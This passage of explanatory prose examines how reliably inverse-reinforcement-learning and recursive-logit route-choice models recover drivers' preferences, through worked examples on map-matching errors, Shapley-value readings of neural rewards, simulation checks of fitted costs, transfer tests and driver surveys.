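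Map-matching errors have a larger effect on the fitted costs of rarely used roads. If 99% of drivers take a motorway and 1% take the service road beside it, the service road's fitted cost is log(99 / 1) = 4.6 units higher at a noise scale of 1. If the matching program wrongly puts 10% of the motorway trips on the service road, the recorded shares become 89.1% and 10.9%, and the difference falls to 2.1 units. The GPS error makes drivers' dislike of the service road appear less than half as strong as it is.

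Fitting one set of weights to a group of drivers can produce a preference that none of them has. Suppose the riverside road's cost is 2 units lower than the ring road's for half of a city's drivers and 2 units higher for the other half. The first group takes the riverside road on 88% of trips and the second on 12%, so its pooled share is 50%. A single set of weights would then imply that the average driver is indifferent, although every driver strongly prefers one of the roads.

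Preferences may also change with experience, as Pan, Li and colleagues assume in their 2019 study of how taxi drivers look for passengers, but one set of weights covers all the Pittsburgh drivers, from newcomers to veterans. The study's results can't be used to correct a route model, because looking for passengers isn't route choice. Even if the weights of new and experienced drivers differed, the reason might be knowledge rather than taste. A new driver may stay on main roads because they don't know the back streets yet.

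### Reading a neural reward

Zhao and Liang use *Shapley values* to divide the neural network's output among its inputs, because the network has no weight for left turns that an analyst could look up. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that feature, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

Suppose a network gives a move a reward of 1 if it is only on a main road, −1 if it is only a left turn, and −2 if it is both. Adding the main road first raises the reward by 1, and adding the left turn then lowers it by 3. Adding the left turn first lowers the reward by 1, and adding the main road then lowers it by another 1. For a move with both features, the main road's Shapley value is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, and the left turn's is −2. The main road's value is zero even though it affects the reward, because it raises the reward without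 a left turn and lowers it with one, and the two effects cancel in the average.

In Shanghai, the distance remaining to the destination has by far the largest average Shapley value. Primary roads, secondary roads and going straight on raise the reward, while turning left, right or back lowers it. The results for roads and turns seem plausible, but the models did not include travel times, so travel time could explain them all.

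Zhao and Liang interpret the higher rewards for links closer to the destination as a preference for shorter routes. But every completed trip ends near the destination, however long the route. A reward for each metre of progress towards the destination is also a potential difference, so without discounting it would add the same total to every route and have no effect on the choice between them.

The network may have learned something more complicated, and Zhao and Liang discount later rewards by 1% per link, so the cancellation wouldn't be exact. The remaining distance also helps keep the generator from producing routes with loops during training, so its large Shapley value could come partly from that and not from the drivers' preferences.

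Shapley values describe the reward for a single move, but a driver chooses a whole route. In one of the paper's examples, the driver takes the turn with the lower immediate reward because of the roads it leads to. To find out what would make drivers change route, an analyst would do better to change a feature along a complete route and recalculate the probabilities.

The most important feature also differs between models fitted to the same Shanghai trips. Route length ranks first in the path-based models, while living streets rank first in the recursive logit. This difference may not reflect people's preferences, because the models use different inputs and a coefficient for a yes-or-no feature isn't directly comparable with one for a length.

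There is some evidence that neural networks can support economic interpretation. Zhao and Liang cite a 2020 study in which Wang and others derived values of time and other economic quantities from networks that predict people's choice of transport mode. The value of time is the effect of an extra minute divided by the effect of an extra dollar, and the noise scale cancels in this ratio. The calculation isn't possible with the Shanghai route data, which include neither travel times nor prices. Tran and colleagues caution that the raw size of a neural reward is not an economic utility.

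One proposal is to keep an ordinary weighted sum for the features planners care about, such as time and price, and add a neural network for everything else. The analyst then has to stop the network from also capturing the effect of time, for example by penalising any overlap between the two parts. Otherwise the time weight could be small simply because the network had captured most of that effect.

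Researchers have also tried translating a trained model into readable rules. Tran and colleagues report that Liang and others did this in 2026 for a model of daily activities and travel fitted to Singapore survey data. Even if the rules reproduce the model's choices perfectly, they explain only the model, which may not have captured what people want.

### Checking the weights themselves

Simulation is the most direct check on fitted costs, because the researcher chooses the true costs. In Zimmermann and Frejinger's simulation, the true cost is 2.00 per unit of travel time plus 0.01 per link. The recursive logit estimated these costs as 2.15 and 0.14, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.07.

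Both estimates are within two standard errors of the true values, but their ratio is far off. A link is worth 0.005 units of travel time, and the estimates imply 0.065, or 13 times as much. This has little effect on route predictions in this network, because routes differ by at most three links and the error in the link cost changes the difference between any two routes by at most 0.39. It would mislead a planner who used the ratio to estimate how much extra travel time drivers would accept for a route with fewer junctions. In the second simulation, where travellers ignored the three slowest routes, the implied value was still about seven times too high.

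Repeating the fit on the same data is a weaker check. Zhao and Liang ran each model three times per data split, and the recursive logit gave identical results each time. This shows that its fitting procedure reliably finds the same answer, but not that a different group of drivers would produce the same weights. Fitting the model to different groups of drivers would test this. Tran and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that account for repeated trips by the same person. Some models make the same predictions under many different sets of link costs, so for these the comparison between groups should use cost differences between whole routes.

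Good predictions in a new place are some evidence that the fitted weights reflect people's preferences, but they aren't conclusive. A general preference for short routes would explain some of the success of Kitani and colleagues' pedestrian costs in a second scene. To test the other weights, a researcher could compare a model that uses only travel time with one that adds the turn and road-type costs learned elsewhere. If the added costs improved predictions in several cities, they would be more likely to reflect something stable about drivers. Tran and colleagues describe 2024 work by Song and others that tested both reward recovery and transfer, using mobile-phone network data on daily activities and travel. Tran and colleagues found that this work provided limited evidence about responses to real transport policies.

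Asking people what they prefer gives evidence that doesn't depend on the route model. In the Pittsburgh survey by Ziebart and colleagues, 18 of the 21 students liked driving on interstates and the other three were indifferent. Fourteen liked taking a longer route to avoid stops, and four disliked it. These answers suggest the direction of a preference but not its size. To estimate the size, researchers could ask a driver to choose between a 10-minute route with several stops and a 12-minute route with none, then vary the time difference until the driver switched. They could compare that difference directly with the fitted costs.

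The taxi drivers rated accidents as the strongest influence on their routes, and the larger model has a feature for accidents, so its fitted weight can also be compared with their ratings. A small weight wouldn't necessarily contradict the drivers, because accidents are rare, traffic reports can be late, and the penalty on large weights most affects features with little data. Asking the same drivers how long a detour they would take to avoid an accident would help distinguish a weak preference from a poorly measured one.
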